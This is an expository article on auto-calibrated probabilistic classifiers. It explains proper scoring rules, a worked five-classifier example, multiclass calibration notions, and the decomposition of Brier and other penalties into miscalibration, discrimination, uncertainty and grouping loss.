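# Auto-calibrated probabilistic classifiers: definition, checks and use in evaluation

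## What it means for a classifier's score to be auto-calibrated

A probabilistic classifier gives each case a score between 0 and 1 for the chance of a yes-or-no event, such as rain tomorrow, a recession next quarter or a default on a loan. The classifier may be a statistical model, a neural network or a human forecaster. It is auto-calibrated if, for every score it uses, the event happens in that proportion of the cases that receive the score. For example, the event happens in 30 percent of the cases that receive a score of 0.3.

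Some notation makes this exact. The *score* S is the number that the classifier outputs for a case. The *outcome* Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The *base rate* P(Y = 1) is the frequency of the event over all cases, whatever their score. The *conditional probability* P(Y = 1 | S = s) is the frequency of the event among only those cases whose score equals s. As s varies, this conditional probability traces out the *calibration curve*, c(s). A classifier is auto-calibrated if

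P(Y = 1 | S) = S with probability one,

which means that c(s) = s for every score that occurs. The words "with probability one" merely excuse scores that have no chance of turning up.

Auto-calibration is defined for a population, an unlimited supply of cases taken together. If a single case has a score of 0.3, its outcome is either 0 or 1, and neither confirms or contradicts the score. As Wilkinson and Ferro point out in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026), one can assess calibration only for a collection of forecasts, not for an individual one.

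### Proper scoring rules

Evaluators also want a figure for how well a score fared on each case. A *scoring rule* turns a score and an outcome into a penalty, and a lower penalty is better. The Brier rule, from a 1950 paper by the meteorologist Glenn Brier, charges the squared difference,

(S − Y)².

The logarithmic rule charges

−Y log S − (1 − Y) log(1 − S),

which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to what actually happened. A score of 0.3 costs 0.49 under the Brier rule if the event happens and 0.09 if it does not; under the logarithmic rule the figures are 1.20 and 0.36. (Brier's own version sums over both classes, so it comes out twice as large.)

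Both rules are *proper*: if the true probability is p, the expected penalty is smallest when the forecaster states p. For the Brier rule the expected penalty of stating s is

p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = p(1 − p) + (s − p)²,

and only the last term depends on s. For the logarithmic rule, the slope of the expected penalty in s is (s − p) / (s(1 − s)), negative below p and positive above it, so the minimum again sits at p. The absolute difference |S − Y| looks just as reasonable and fails. With p = 0.3, an honest 0.3 costs 0.42 on average, while a flat 0 costs only 0.30. A forecaster whose pay depends on that rule does best by exaggerating.

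There are infinitely many proper rules. Krüger and Ziegel (2019), in *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance*, give a construction that goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage. For any convex function φ, the loss φ(y) − φ(s) − φ′(s)(y − s) for score s and outcome y is a proper rule. Choosing φ(z) = z² gives the Brier rule. Tsyplakov (2013), in *Evaluation of Probabilistic Forecasts*, explains that proper rules also arise from decisions. A user takes the action that looks best given the forecast, and the forecast is scored by the resulting payoff. Suppose a precaution costs 0.25 and averts a loss of 1. The user takes it whenever the score exceeds 0.25, and pays 0.25 in that case and y otherwise. This payment is a proper rule, though it doesn't distinguish between scores on the same side of 0.25.

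Among all the cases that share the score s, the event has probability c(s), so under a proper scoring rule, stating c(s) for these cases gives the lowest expected penalty. An auto-calibrated classifier already states c(s) as its score, and relabelling its scores cannot lower its expected penalty. Relabelling can lower the expected penalty of any other classifier, which is the basis for splitting a mean penalty into parts for miscalibration and discrimination.

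### The prefix and the older names

"Auto" means "self" and refers to the information used to judge the score. Krüger and Ziegel explain that an auto-calibrated forecast is optimal relative to the information it generates itself. If a classifier is auto-calibrated, somebody who learns only that a case has score 0.3 should put the chance of the event at 0.3.

The term comes from Tsyplakov (2011), *Evaluating Density Forecasts*, a comment on a dispute among forecasters of quantities such as inflation. Their forecasts are whole probability distributions, and Tsyplakov complained that the disputants had no consistent definition of calibration. Tsyplakov extended the classical condition for 0/1 outcomes to distributions by requiring that the outcome, given the forecast, follow the forecast distribution, and called this auto-calibration. The 2013 paper returns to the 0/1 case as the easiest way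 to understand the idea.

The idea of auto-calibration is much older than the term. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, described American programmes in which weather forecasters stated probabilities from their own judgement, and concluded that they could do so reliably. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, gave the definition that later authors quote most readily: a forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, 30 percent of the events given a probability of 30 percent occur in the long run. Dawid also plotted the long-run frequency against the stated probability and called the plot the forecaster's empirical calibration curve. Murphy and Winkler (1987), in *A general framework for forecast verification*, put scores and outcomes into one joint distribution and factored it in two ways. Their "calibration-refinement"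 factorization multiplies the distribution of the scores by the distribution of the outcome given the score, and auto-calibration constrains only the second factor.

Auto-calibration goes by several names. Meteorologists call it *reliability*, as Bröcker does in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008). Gneiting and Ranjan call it *conditional calibration* for binary outcomes. Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah, who work with many classes, call it *calibration in the strong sense* in *Calibration tests in multi-class classification* (2019). *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration* (October 2026) still gives "distribution calibration" as an alternative to "auto-calibration". Krüger and Ziegel note that in much of the work on binary outcomes it is just called *calibration*.

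### Four groups and five classifiers

An invented population of four equally common groups of cases illustrates the definition. The event has probability 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8 in the four groups, and the base rate is the average of these, 0.45. Each of five classifiers, A to E, gives all cases in the same group the same score.

| Group | Event probability | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
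| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.8 |
| Mean | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Classifiers A, B, C and E are all auto-calibrated. A gives each group its own probability as a score, so c(s) = s at all four scores. B gives groups 1 and 2 a score of 0.2. These groups make up equal parts of the cases with that score, so the event happens in (0.1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.2 of them. B gives groups 3 and 4 a score of 0.7, and the event frequency there is (0.6 + 0.8)/2 = 0.7. C gives every case the base rate. E gives the two extreme groups their own probabilities and the two middle groups their average, (0.3 + 0.6)/2 = 0.45.

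D is not auto-calibrated. Among cases with scores of 0.05, 0.15, 0.70 and 0.90, the event happens with frequency 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8 respectively. The low scores are too low and the high scores too high, which is the usual pattern of overconfidence. D's mean score still equals the base rate, because the errors cancel over the whole population. D is therefore *calibrated on average*, a weaker property that many authors call marginal calibration. Averaging both sides of the definition over the scores shows that auto-calibration implies calibration on average, but D is a counterexample to the converse.

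C shows that an auto-calibrated score can carry little information. Dawid noted that a weather forecaster who always quotes the long-run frequency of rain is calibrated, and *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) makes the same point about a model that returns the class frequencies for every input. Conversely, a classifier can be as accurate as A without being auto-calibrated. One that puts all its probability on the likelier class would here give scores of 0, 0, 1 and 1. Its predictions of the likelier outcome are right 75 percent of the time, exactly as often as A's, but it is not auto-calibrated, because the event happens in 20 percent of the cases with score 0 and only 70 percent of the cases with score 1.

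### Scores as probabilities given some information

Each of the four auto-calibrated classifiers is the probability of the event given some way of sorting the cases. A sorts them into four cells, B into two and E into three, while C puts them all in one. Probability theorists call such a sorting an *information set*. A general result covers all four classifiers, and its proof takes one line.

The line uses the *tower property* of conditional expectation. If one sorts cases finely, takes the event probability in each cell, and then averages those probabilities within coarser cells, the result equals the event probability in the coarser cells. Let H be any information set and let the score be S = P(Y = 1 | H). The score depends on H alone, so sorting by score is at most as fine as sorting by H. Hence

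P(Y = 1 | S) = E[ P(Y = 1 | H) | S ] = E[ S | S ] = S.

The cases with score 0.2 may come from many cells of H, but the event has probability exactly 0.2 in each of those cells, so it also has probability 0.2 across all of them combined.

Taking H to be all the features of a case shows that the ideal probability, P(Y = 1 | features), is auto-calibrated. Taking H to be any coarser summary of the features shows that averaging this probability within each cell of the summary keeps the property. Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, state the result in this form and conclude that a problem typically has infinitely many calibrated classifiers, which is encouraging because the ideal one is almost impossible to find. Conversely, an auto-calibrated score is the right probability given the score itself, so, as Wilkinson and Ferro put it,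 a forecast is auto-calibrated if and only if there is some information set for which it is ideal.

The averages must use the actual frequencies of the groups. If group 1 were three times as common as group 2, the right score for the two together would be 0.15, and B's 0.2 would be wrong. A classifier can lose its calibration in this way when it is applied to a new population. The averaging must also be over cases, because averaging the scores of two classifiers spoils the calibration. The mean of B's and E's scores is 0.15, 0.325, 0.575 and 0.75 in the four groups, always too close to the middle. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) prove in *Combining Predictive Distributions* that a weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts, with all weights positive, is uncalibrated. No two groups share the same pair of scores from B and E, so somebody who had both scores could reconstruct A, but the simple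 average does not make full use of that information.

### What the property leaves open

Among all cases that classifier B scores 0.2, the event has probability 0.2, but the probability is 0.3 in group 2 and 0.1 in group 1. Suppose the precaution from the earlier example is available, at a cost of 0.25 against a loss of 1. Checking that B is auto-calibrated would not reveal that its users never take the precaution for anyone in group 2, even though it costs less than the expected loss of 0.3 there.

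Auto-calibration also does not guarantee accurate average scores within subgroups that people care about for other reasons. Suppose groups 1 and 3 live in the north and groups 2 and 4 in the south. B's mean score is 0.45 in both regions, but the event happens in 35 percent of northern cases and 55 percent of southern ones. B's scores are therefore 10 points too high on average in the north and 10 points too low in the south, even though B is auto-calibrated. An auto-calibrated classifier can also rank groups incorrectly. One that sorted cases by region alone would be auto-calibrated with scores of 0.35 in the north and 0.55 in the south, but it would rank group 2 above group 3, whose event probability is twice as high.

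A's scores are correct for individuals only relative to the four groups. If another feature split group 4 into cases at 0.7 and cases at 0.9, A's 0.8 would be an average over those cases, just as B's 0.2 is an average over groups 1 and 2. Dawid doubted that one could ever select days "identical in all relevant respects" and so give meaning to the true probability of rain on a particular day. He saw it as an advantage of calibration that it doesn't need this notion.

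Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, describe auto-calibration as the strongest notion that refers only to the forecast and the outcome. Anything stronger has to bring in further information. The most direct way is to condition on covariates, that is, on recorded features Z of the case, and to require

P(Y = 1 | S, Z) = S.

If Z is the group, only A of the five classifiers passes. *Multicalibration* is a weaker requirement: c(s) = s must hold, up to a small tolerance, within each subgroup on a chosen list, and the subgroups may overlap. Resin and colleagues trace the idea to work by Hébert-Johnson and others in 2018 and connect it with questions of fairness. Whether a classifier passes depends on the list. With groups 1 and 2 as one subgroup and groups 3 and 4 as the other, B passes, and C and E fail. If the list includes north and south, B also fails, because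 its northern cases with score 0.2 all belong to group 1.

Other forecasters' scores can also serve as the extra information. Strähl and Ziegel, in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2015), require a forecast to be calibrated given its competitors' forecasts as well as its own value. E is not cross-calibrated with respect to B, because a case with 0.45 from E and 0.2 from B must belong to group 2, where the event probability is 0.3. Wilkinson and Ferro consider one forecaster who updates a forecast for the same event, and require each new forecast to be calibrated given all the earlier ones. Updating from C to B to A meets this requirement, but updating from E to B does not, even though E and B are each auto-calibrated.

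Dawid's 1982 theorem is an early relative of these conditions. It concerns a coherent forecaster, one whose forecasts all derive from a single probability distribution, updated daily as outcomes arrive. Suppose someone selects test days, deciding on each day using only what was known the day before. If the selection continues indefinitely, the forecaster must be certain that the difference between the mean forecast and the frequency of the event on those days will shrink to zero. Dawid found this troubling because it leaves the forecaster no room to suspect miscalibration, whatever the record looks like. The theorem also suggests stricter checks, made on days selected in this way. For example, a forecaster who has seen rain on r of n days might give the probability of rain as (r + 1)/(n + 2). If the frequency of rain settles down, the forecasts converge to the same value, so the forecaster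 passes the ordinary check almost regardless of the weather. But if rain tends to cluster, its frequency on days that follow a rainy day will be higher than the forecast.

### Forecaster and examiner

The person who checks a forecast seldom has the same information as the person who made it. Tsyplakov (2015), in *Theoretical Guidelines for a Partially Informed Forecast Examiner*, gives the example of inflation forecasts by the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank. An outside examiner has the official statistics of the day but cannot know everything the bank's staff knew. Which calibration condition can such an examiner fairly impose?

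Suppose the examiner of classifier A knows only whether a case belongs to the lower half of the population (groups 1 and 2) or the upper half. Given that knowledge alone, the event probability in the lower half is 0.2. An examiner who insisted on that number would reject A's 0.1 and 0.3, which are better than anything the examiner could produce. Tsyplakov's remedy is to count the forecast itself as part of the evidence. A forecast is *conditionally auto-calibrated* given the examiner's information Ψ if

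P(Y = 1 | Ψ, S) = S.

A passes because its score adds to the examiner's information and equals the event probability given the score and that information. E fails because a case in the lower half with a score of 0.45 must be in group 2, where the event probability is 0.3. If the examiner has no information, the test reduces to plain auto-calibration, and E passes.

Any forecast that is ideal for an information set containing the examiner's own will pass this check. A forecast can fail when the examiner knows something that the forecaster ignored. For example, B is ideal for somebody who knows the half, but an examiner who knows the region will find it miscalibrated. Tsyplakov adds a fairness rule that the examiner may use only information that existed when the forecast was made. Examiners often don't know what information a forecast is based on, and then they can test nothing stronger than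 conditional auto-calibration with respect to their own information.

### Two classes and more than two

Much of the machine-learning literature on calibration deals with many classes, where a forecast is a list of probabilities, one for each class. There the word "calibration" covers several properties that are not equivalent. Resin and colleagues arrange them in a hierarchy with *auto-calibration* at the top. It requires that, among the cases that receive a given list, the classes occur with exactly the listed probabilities. *Class-wise calibration* considers each class separately and conditions only on its probability. *Confidence calibration* concerns only the class with the highest probability. For example, when that probability is 0.6, the classifier must be right 60 percent of the time. *Class-wise confidence calibration* requires the same separately for each predicted class.

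Vaicenavicius and colleagues give an example of a three-class classifier that has all the weaker calibration properties but not the strongest. It outputs six different lists of class probabilities, each equally often. Each row below shows one list, with the true probability of each class in parentheses after the predicted one.

| First class | Second class | Third class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (0.2) | 0.3 (0.2) | 0.6 (0.6) |
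| 0.3 (0.2) | 0.1 (0.2) | 0.6 (0.6) |
| 0.1 (0.0) | 0.6 (0.7) | 0.3 (0.3) |
| 0.6 (0.7) | 0.1 (0.0) | 0.3 (0.3) |
| 0.3 (0.4) | 0.6 (0.5) | 0.1 (0.1) |
| 0.6 (0.5) | 0.3 (0.4) | 0.1 (0.1) |

Every list is wrong, but the errors cancel when each class is checked separately. For example, the first class has a stated probability of 0.6 in the fourth and sixth rows, where its true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.5, which average 0.6. The same happens for every class and every stated value. The highest stated probability, which is always 0.6, is also right on average. The errors can cancel because lists that give one class 0.6 can divide the remaining 0.4 differently between the other two, and a class-wise check groups these lists together.

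With two classes, a score of 0.6 for the event fixes 0.4 for its absence, so conditioning on one class's probability is the same as conditioning on the whole forecast, and class-wise calibration is equivalent to auto-calibration. Class-wise confidence calibration is also equivalent, since the predicted class and its probability together determine the score. Confidence calibration is weaker because it does not condition on the predicted class. Vaicenavicius and colleagues, and Silva Filho and colleagues in the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021), incorrectly state that it is equivalent to the stronger notions for two classes. As a counterexample, suppose half the cases have score 0.7 and event probability 0.8, and the other half have score 0.3 and event probability 0.4. The classifier always gives its predicted class probability 0.7, and its prediction is right in 80 percent of the first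 half and 60 percent of the second, or 70 percent overall. Confidence calibration therefore holds, although both scores are wrong.

The collapse also takes in a notion from the forecasting of quantities. When a forecast is a distribution, the usual check is the *probability integral transform*: one notes the share of the forecast distribution that lies at or below the actual outcome, and over many forecasts these shares should spread evenly between 0 and 1. For a 0/1 outcome one adds a random draw, uniform between 0 and 1 − S if the event fails to happen and between 1 − S and 1 if it happens. Gneiting and Ranjan prove that these draws are uniform overall exactly when the classifier is auto-calibrated (the result is Theorem 2.11 in the version published in 2013). Half of the proof is the general fact that an ideal forecast passes the check. The other half goes as follows. For cases with score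 s, the density of the draws is (1 − c(s))/(1 − s) to the left of 1 − s and c(s)/s to the right, so at the point 1 − s it jumps by

(c(s) − s) / (s(1 − s)).

Each score can make the density jump only at its own point, so jumps from different scores cannot cancel, and a flat density implies c(s) = s for every score. For classifier D, the density rises by about 0.26 at the point 0.95, which shows that the score of 0.05 is miscalibrated. With three classes, the forecast distribution has two steps, and different forecasts can have a step at the same point, so their errors can cancel there and leave the density flat. Gneiting and Ranjan give an example with just two forecasts.

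With two classes, confidence calibration and calibration on average are still separate, weaker properties, and their names are easy to confuse. An influential 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues introduced confidence calibration as "perfect calibration". Some authors use "marginal calibration" for the class-wise property, which is the same as auto-calibration when there are two classes, while others use it for calibration on average, which D has. The surest way to tell which property a paper means is to check what it conditions on. With two classes, auto-calibration involves only a single score, so one curve over the interval from 0 to 1 is enough to check it. For more classes or continuous outcomes, Resin and colleagues regard it as very hard to check.

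## How proper scoring rules separate calibration from discrimination

Relabelling a classifier's scores can lower its mean penalty only if the classifier is not auto-calibrated, so the largest possible reduction is a natural measure of miscalibration. The penalty that remains after the best relabelling depends only on how well the scores separate the cases. The mean penalty is therefore the sum of two terms, one for miscalibration and one for discrimination.

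### The Brier penalty

Among the cases with score s, the event has probability c(s), so by the formula for the expected Brier penalty in the previous section their mean penalty is

E[(S − Y)² | S = s] = c(s)(1 − c(s)) + (s − c(s))².

Here c(s)(1 − c(s)) is what the same cases would cost if their score were c(s), and (s − c(s))² is the squared distance between the actual score and c(s). Averaging over all scores gives

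E(S − Y)² = E(c(S) − Y)² + E(S − c(S))².

The expected penalty is thus the expected penalty of the recalibrated score c(S) plus a nonnegative distance, the *miscalibration* (MCB), which is zero only if the classifier is auto-calibrated. For classifier D, the recalibrated scores are 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8. Their squared distances from D's own scores are 0.0025, 0.0225, 0.01 and 0.01, so D's MCB is the average, 0.01125.

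The penalty of the recalibrated score splits again. Write b for the base rate. The mean of c(S) is b, because averaging the event frequency over all scores gives the overall frequency. Hence

E[c(S)(1 − c(S))] = b − E[c(S)²] = b(1 − b) − E(c(S) − b)².

The quantity b(1 − b) is the penalty for giving every case the base rate, as classifier C does. It is the same for all classifiers on a given population and goes by the name of *uncertainty*, UNC. The *discrimination*, DSC, is E(c(S) − b)², the variance of the recalibrated score. It is large when the scores separate cases with a high event frequency from cases with a low one. Putting the pieces together,

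penalty = MCB − DSC + UNC.

| Classifier | Expected Brier penalty | MCB | DSC | UNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.175 | 0 | 0.0725 | 0.2475 |
| B | 0.185 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.2475 |
| C | 0.2475 | 0 | 0 | 0.2475 |
| D | 0.18625 | 0.01125 | 0.0725 | 0.2475 |
| E | 0.18625 | 0 | 0.06125 | 0.2475 |

D and E have the same penalty for different reasons. D divides the cases into the same groups as A but gives those groups the wrong scores, so replacing its scores with c(S) turns it into A and lowers the penalty to 0.175. E's scores are already correct, but its penalty is higher than A's because it gives groups 2 and 3 the same score, and relabelling the scores cannot separate them.

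Tsyplakov traces the two-part version of this formula to Sanders in 1963. Allan Murphy introduced the three-part version in 1973, and meteorologists still call its parts reliability, resolution and uncertainty. According to Siegert (2017), in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Murphy's derivation was long and involved solving quadratic equations repeatedly. Siegert's derivation needs only three mean penalties: one for the issued scores, one for the recalibrated scores and one for a reference forecast, usually the base rate. MCB is the issued penalty minus the recalibrated one, DSC is the reference penalty minus the recalibrated one, and UNC is the reference penalty itself. MCB − DSC + UNC therefore trivially equals the issued penalty, whatever the three values are. The Brier rule is special in that its MCB and DSC are also mean squared distances.

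The identity is trivial, so its parts are only as meaningful as the recalibration and the reference used to compute them. Siegert illustrates this with forecasts of European summer temperature from 1983 to 2009, under a proper rule that measures penalties in degrees. The discrimination was 0.079 degrees when the reference was the distribution of temperatures over the whole period, but 0.043 degrees when it was a simple prediction from the previous summer. Summers had been getting warmer, and the whole-period reference did not account for this trend, which made the forecasts look better than they were.

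### Any proper rule

Nothing in the argument depends on squares. Let ℓ(s, y) be the penalty that a proper rule charges for score s and outcome y. If the event has probability p, the expected penalty for stating s is

ℓ(s, p) = p ℓ(s, 1) + (1 − p) ℓ(s, 0).

The *entropy* e(p) = ℓ(p, p) is the expected penalty for stating the true probability p. The *divergence* d(s, p) = ℓ(s, p) − e(p) is the extra expected penalty for stating s instead. A rule is proper exactly when the divergence is never negative. The proof in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* has four steps.

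1. Among the cases with score s, the event has probability c(s), so their mean penalty is ℓ(s, c(s)) = e(c(s)) + d(s, c(s)).
2. Averaging over the scores gives E ℓ(S, Y) = E e(c(S)) + E d(S, c(S)). This is again the penalty of the recalibrated score plus a non-negative distance.
3. For the constant forecast b, the expected penalty ℓ(b, p) is linear in p, and the mean of c(S) is b. Therefore E ℓ(b, c(S)) = ℓ(b, b) = e(b). Since ℓ(b, c(S)) is also e(c(S)) + d(b, c(S)), it follows that E e(c(S)) = e(b) − E d(b, c(S)).
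4. Substituting this into step 2 gives E ℓ(S, Y) = E d(S, c(S)) − E d(b, c(S)) + e(b), which is MCB − DSC + UNC.

DeGroot and Fienberg gave a similar result for 0/1 outcomes in 1982. Bröcker extended it to several classes, but reports learning of their work only while preparing the paper. Tsyplakov gives the two-part version for forecasts that are full probability distributions.

For the rules that Savage's construction produces from a convex function φ, the divergence has a familiar look:

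d(s, p) = φ(p) − φ(s) − φ′(s)(p − s).

A scoring rule can be applied with a probability p in place of the outcome. Delong and Wüthrich (2026) use this in *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* to build a version of the decomposition. The miscalibration term, MCB, is the mean penalty for the prediction S when the target is the calibration curve c(S). The discrimination term, DSC, is the mean penalty for predicting the base rate against the same target. Once the calibration curve is known, both can be computed without the individual outcomes.

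Under the logarithmic rule, e is Shannon's entropy and d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

d(s, p) = p log(p/s) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − s)).

D's expected logarithmic penalty is 0.567, which is 0.040 for miscalibration, minus 0.161 for discrimination, plus 0.688 for uncertainty. E's is 0.550, with the same uncertainty, no miscalibration and a discrimination of 0.138. E therefore does better than D under the logarithmic rule, although they tie under the Brier rule.

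MCB = 0 implies that a classifier is auto-calibrated only if the scoring rule is strictly proper, like the Brier or logarithmic rule. Under a rule that is proper but not strictly proper, the true probability minimises the expected penalty, but other probabilities may do equally well. For example, under the payment rule for a precaution that costs 0.5 and averts a loss of 1, each of D's scores leads to the same action as its recalibrated version, so D has MCB = 0 even though all its scores are wrong.

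### The expected penalty from the scores alone

If a classifier is auto-calibrated, c(S) = S, the distance in step 2 vanishes, and

E ℓ(S, Y) = E e(S).

The right-hand side contains no outcomes. For the Brier rule the expected penalty is the mean of S(1 − S), and for the logarithmic rule it is the mean of −S log S − (1 − S) log(1 − S). Half of B's cases have score 0.2 and half have 0.7, so its expected Brier penalty is (0.16 + 0.21)/2 = 0.185, as in the table. Anyone who trusts that B is auto-calibrated could compute this from a new batch of scores before observing any outcomes.

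For D the shortcut goes badly wrong. The mean of S(1 − S) over its four scores is

(0.0475 + 0.1275 + 0.21 + 0.09)/4 = 0.11875,

while its true expected penalty is 0.18625. The figure of 0.11875 is also well below A's 0.175, which is the lowest expected penalty that any classifier can reach from knowledge of the group alone. This is typical of overconfidence. Pushing scores towards 0 and 1 makes S(1 − S) smaller whether or not the classifier has learned anything.

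A difference between the two figures therefore means that a classifier is not auto-calibrated, but the figures can also agree when it is not. A classifier that scores every case 0.5 has a mean S(1 − S) of 0.25 and a Brier penalty of 0.25 on every case, whatever the outcome. The figures agree, yet the classifier is not auto-calibrated on the four-group population, where the event happens in only 45 percent of cases.

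### What a low penalty does not establish

A lower Brier penalty is not evidence of better calibration. In the table, D is miscalibrated and has a penalty of 0.18625, while C is auto-calibrated and has a penalty of 0.2475. Choosing the lower penalty would mean choosing D, which is usually the right choice because D distinguishes the groups and C does not. It is therefore a mistake to treat the Brier penalty as a measure of calibration, as some papers do. For example, *Probabilistic Scores of Classifiers, Calibration is not Enough* (Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and colleagues, 2024) lists it as a common calibration metric.

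The size of a penalty also depends heavily on the base rate. If an event happens in 1 case out of 100, a forecaster who always states 0 has an expected Brier penalty of 0.01. This is far below A's 0.175, but slightly worse than the 0.0099 that a forecaster would get by always stating the base rate, which is the uncertainty (UNC) of this population. Penalties are comparable between classifiers on the same cases, because UNC is the same for each classifier and cancels.

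Solar flare forecasts show the trade-off in practice. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) examined day-ahead forecasts for 2016 and 2017 and estimated c(S) from the record by isotonic regression, which the next section explains. The uncertainty was 0.211.

| Source of the forecast | Mean Brier penalty | MCB | DSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean Space Weather Agency | 0.184 | 0.007 | 0.035 |
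| Trinity College Dublin | 0.193 | 0.034 | 0.052 |

The Korean forecast had the lower penalty because it was better calibrated, but the Dublin forecast separated flare days from quiet days better. After recalibration, the Dublin forecast's penalty would be 0.211 − 0.052 = 0.159 and the Korean forecast's would be 0.176, so the order would reverse. Both figures are somewhat optimistic because the recalibration used the same days as the evaluation. Under the logarithmic rule, the Korean forecast had an infinite penalty because it had given probability 0 to an event that happened or probability 1 to one that didn't. Only MCB was infinite, and DSC was 0.085.

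Bröcker uses the decomposition to warn that a proper rule may rank an unreliable forecast below another even if it contains all the information in the other, because its miscalibration can outweigh its advantage in discrimination. For example, anyone who sees D's score knows the group and could work out B's score from it, yet D has a higher loss than B (0.18625 versus 0.185).

### Sharpness subject to calibration

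*Sharpness* is how far the scores spread towards 0 and 1, and it depends on the scores alone. For forecasts of quantities, it is how narrow the forecast distributions are. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, proposed that a forecaster should maximise sharpness subject to calibration. They used a simulation to show why calibration checks are not enough on their own. In each of 10,000 rounds, the computer drew a number μ at random and then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. One forecaster knew μ and issued the correct distribution. Another ignored μ and always issued the long-run distribution of outcomes, and two more issued distorted versions of the correct distribution. All four had probability integral transform histograms that looked flat, so they passed the usual check described in the previous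 section. But the average width of their 90 percent forecast intervals was 3.29 for the informed forecaster, 4.65 for the one who ignored μ, and 3.68 and 3.62 for the other two.

This led Gneiting and colleagues to conjecture, in deliberately loose terms, that maximising sharpness subject to calibration is equivalent to issuing the ideal forecast. Whether this holds depends on what "calibration" means, because they also constructed forecasters who pass the probability integral transform check and are sharper than the ideal forecaster. In one example, outcomes have a standard deviation of 1 on odd days and 0.25 on even days. The forecaster's distributions are too narrow on odd days and too wide on even days, and these errors cancel in the histogram of transform values. The average forecast variance is 0.39, compared with 0.53 for the ideal forecaster.

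With 0/1 outcomes, calibration on average is just as inadequate. A classifier could give a score of 1 to a random 45 percent of the cases in the four-group population and 0 to the rest. Its mean score would equal the base rate and its scores would be as sharp as possible, but its expected Brier penalty would be 0.495, twice that of C.

Tsyplakov showed that the conjecture is true if calibration means auto-calibration. The argument needs only what has gone before:

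- The entropy e(S) measures how vague a score is, so a low mean entropy means a sharp classifier. For the Brier rule e(S) is S(1 − S), which is largest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1.
- For an auto-calibrated classifier, the mean entropy is equal to the expected penalty. Among auto-calibrated classifiers, being sharper and having a lower expected penalty are therefore the same thing.
- For a given body of information, the probability of the event given that information has the lowest expected penalty of all the scores one could base on it. This ideal score is also auto-calibrated, so no auto-calibrated score based on the same information can be sharper.

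A forecaster with additional features can always ignore them, so the ideal forecast based on the larger set of features has an expected penalty no higher than that of the ideal forecast based on the smaller set. It is also at least as sharp.

In the example, the group is the only information available, and A is the ideal score. Under the Brier rule, sharpness is measured by the variance of the scores, which is 0.0725 for A, 0.0625 for B, 0.06125 for E and 0 for C. D's variance is much higher, at 0.12875, but this is not a strength because D is not auto-calibrated. A is the sharpest of the four auto-calibrated classifiers under every proper rule. The order of B and E depends on the rule, since B has the lower expected Brier penalty and E the lower expected logarithmic penalty (0.550 against 0.556).

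The principle is of limited use as a practical method, and Tsyplakov concedes that perfect auto-calibration may be too much to ask of real forecasts. It is mainly useful for explaining why proper scoring rules weigh calibration and sharpness sensibly. A forecaster who exaggerates appears sharper but is less well calibrated, and under a proper rule this never improves the score on average.

### The grouping loss

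Discrimination compares a classifier with the base rate. One can also compare it with the best that the features allow, and ask how much of the penalty comes from information that the score has thrown away. Let Q be the probability of the event given all the features of a case. Since the score is itself computed from the features, the first step of the proof applies again, this time to c(S) among cases with the same features. For the Brier rule the result is

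E(S − Y)² = E(S − c(S))² + E(c(S) − Q)² + E[Q(1 − Q)].

The middle term is the *grouping loss*, the average variance of the true probabilities among cases that share a score. *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification* (Kull and Flach, 2015) includes it in a four-term decomposition. The last term is the *irreducible loss*, which remains even for someone who knows Q exactly.

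B gives a score of 0.2 to cases with event probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3, and a score of 0.7 to cases with event probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8. Each probability is 0.1 away from its score, so B's grouping loss is 0.1² = 0.010, which is the difference between B's penalty of 0.185 and A's of 0.175. E's grouping loss is 0.01125, the same as D's miscalibration, which is why D and E have the same penalty. C's grouping loss is 0.0725, the full variance of the event probability across the groups. A and D have no grouping loss because each gives every group a different score.

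The two remaining terms in Kull and Flach's decomposition come from dividing the miscalibration. Part of it, the *adjustment loss*, arises because the average score is wrong, and the rest is the calibration loss that remains after correcting the average. For the Brier rule the division is

E(S − c(S))² = (E[S] − b)² + Var(S − c(S)).

Adding 0.1 to each of A's scores would make its miscalibration 0.01, all of it adjustment loss, which subtracting 0.1 would remove. D's average score is already right, so its adjustment loss is zero and subtracting a constant would only increase its loss.

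Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, extend the three-term split to every proper scoring rule and use it to identify which remedy reduces which loss. Relabelling scores can remove miscalibration but leaves the grouping loss unchanged. Reducing the grouping loss requires a score that retains more of the information in the features, and only better features can reduce the irreducible loss. Under the logarithmic rule, the grouping loss is the information that the features carry about the outcome beyond what the score conveys (the conditional mutual information), and for B this loss is 0.028.

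A calibration curve doesn't show the grouping loss because it plots only c(s), the average over all cases with score s. Measuring the loss requires Q, which is seldom available outside simulations. For real data, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado suggest using a powerful reference model in place of Q, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well that model approximates Q.

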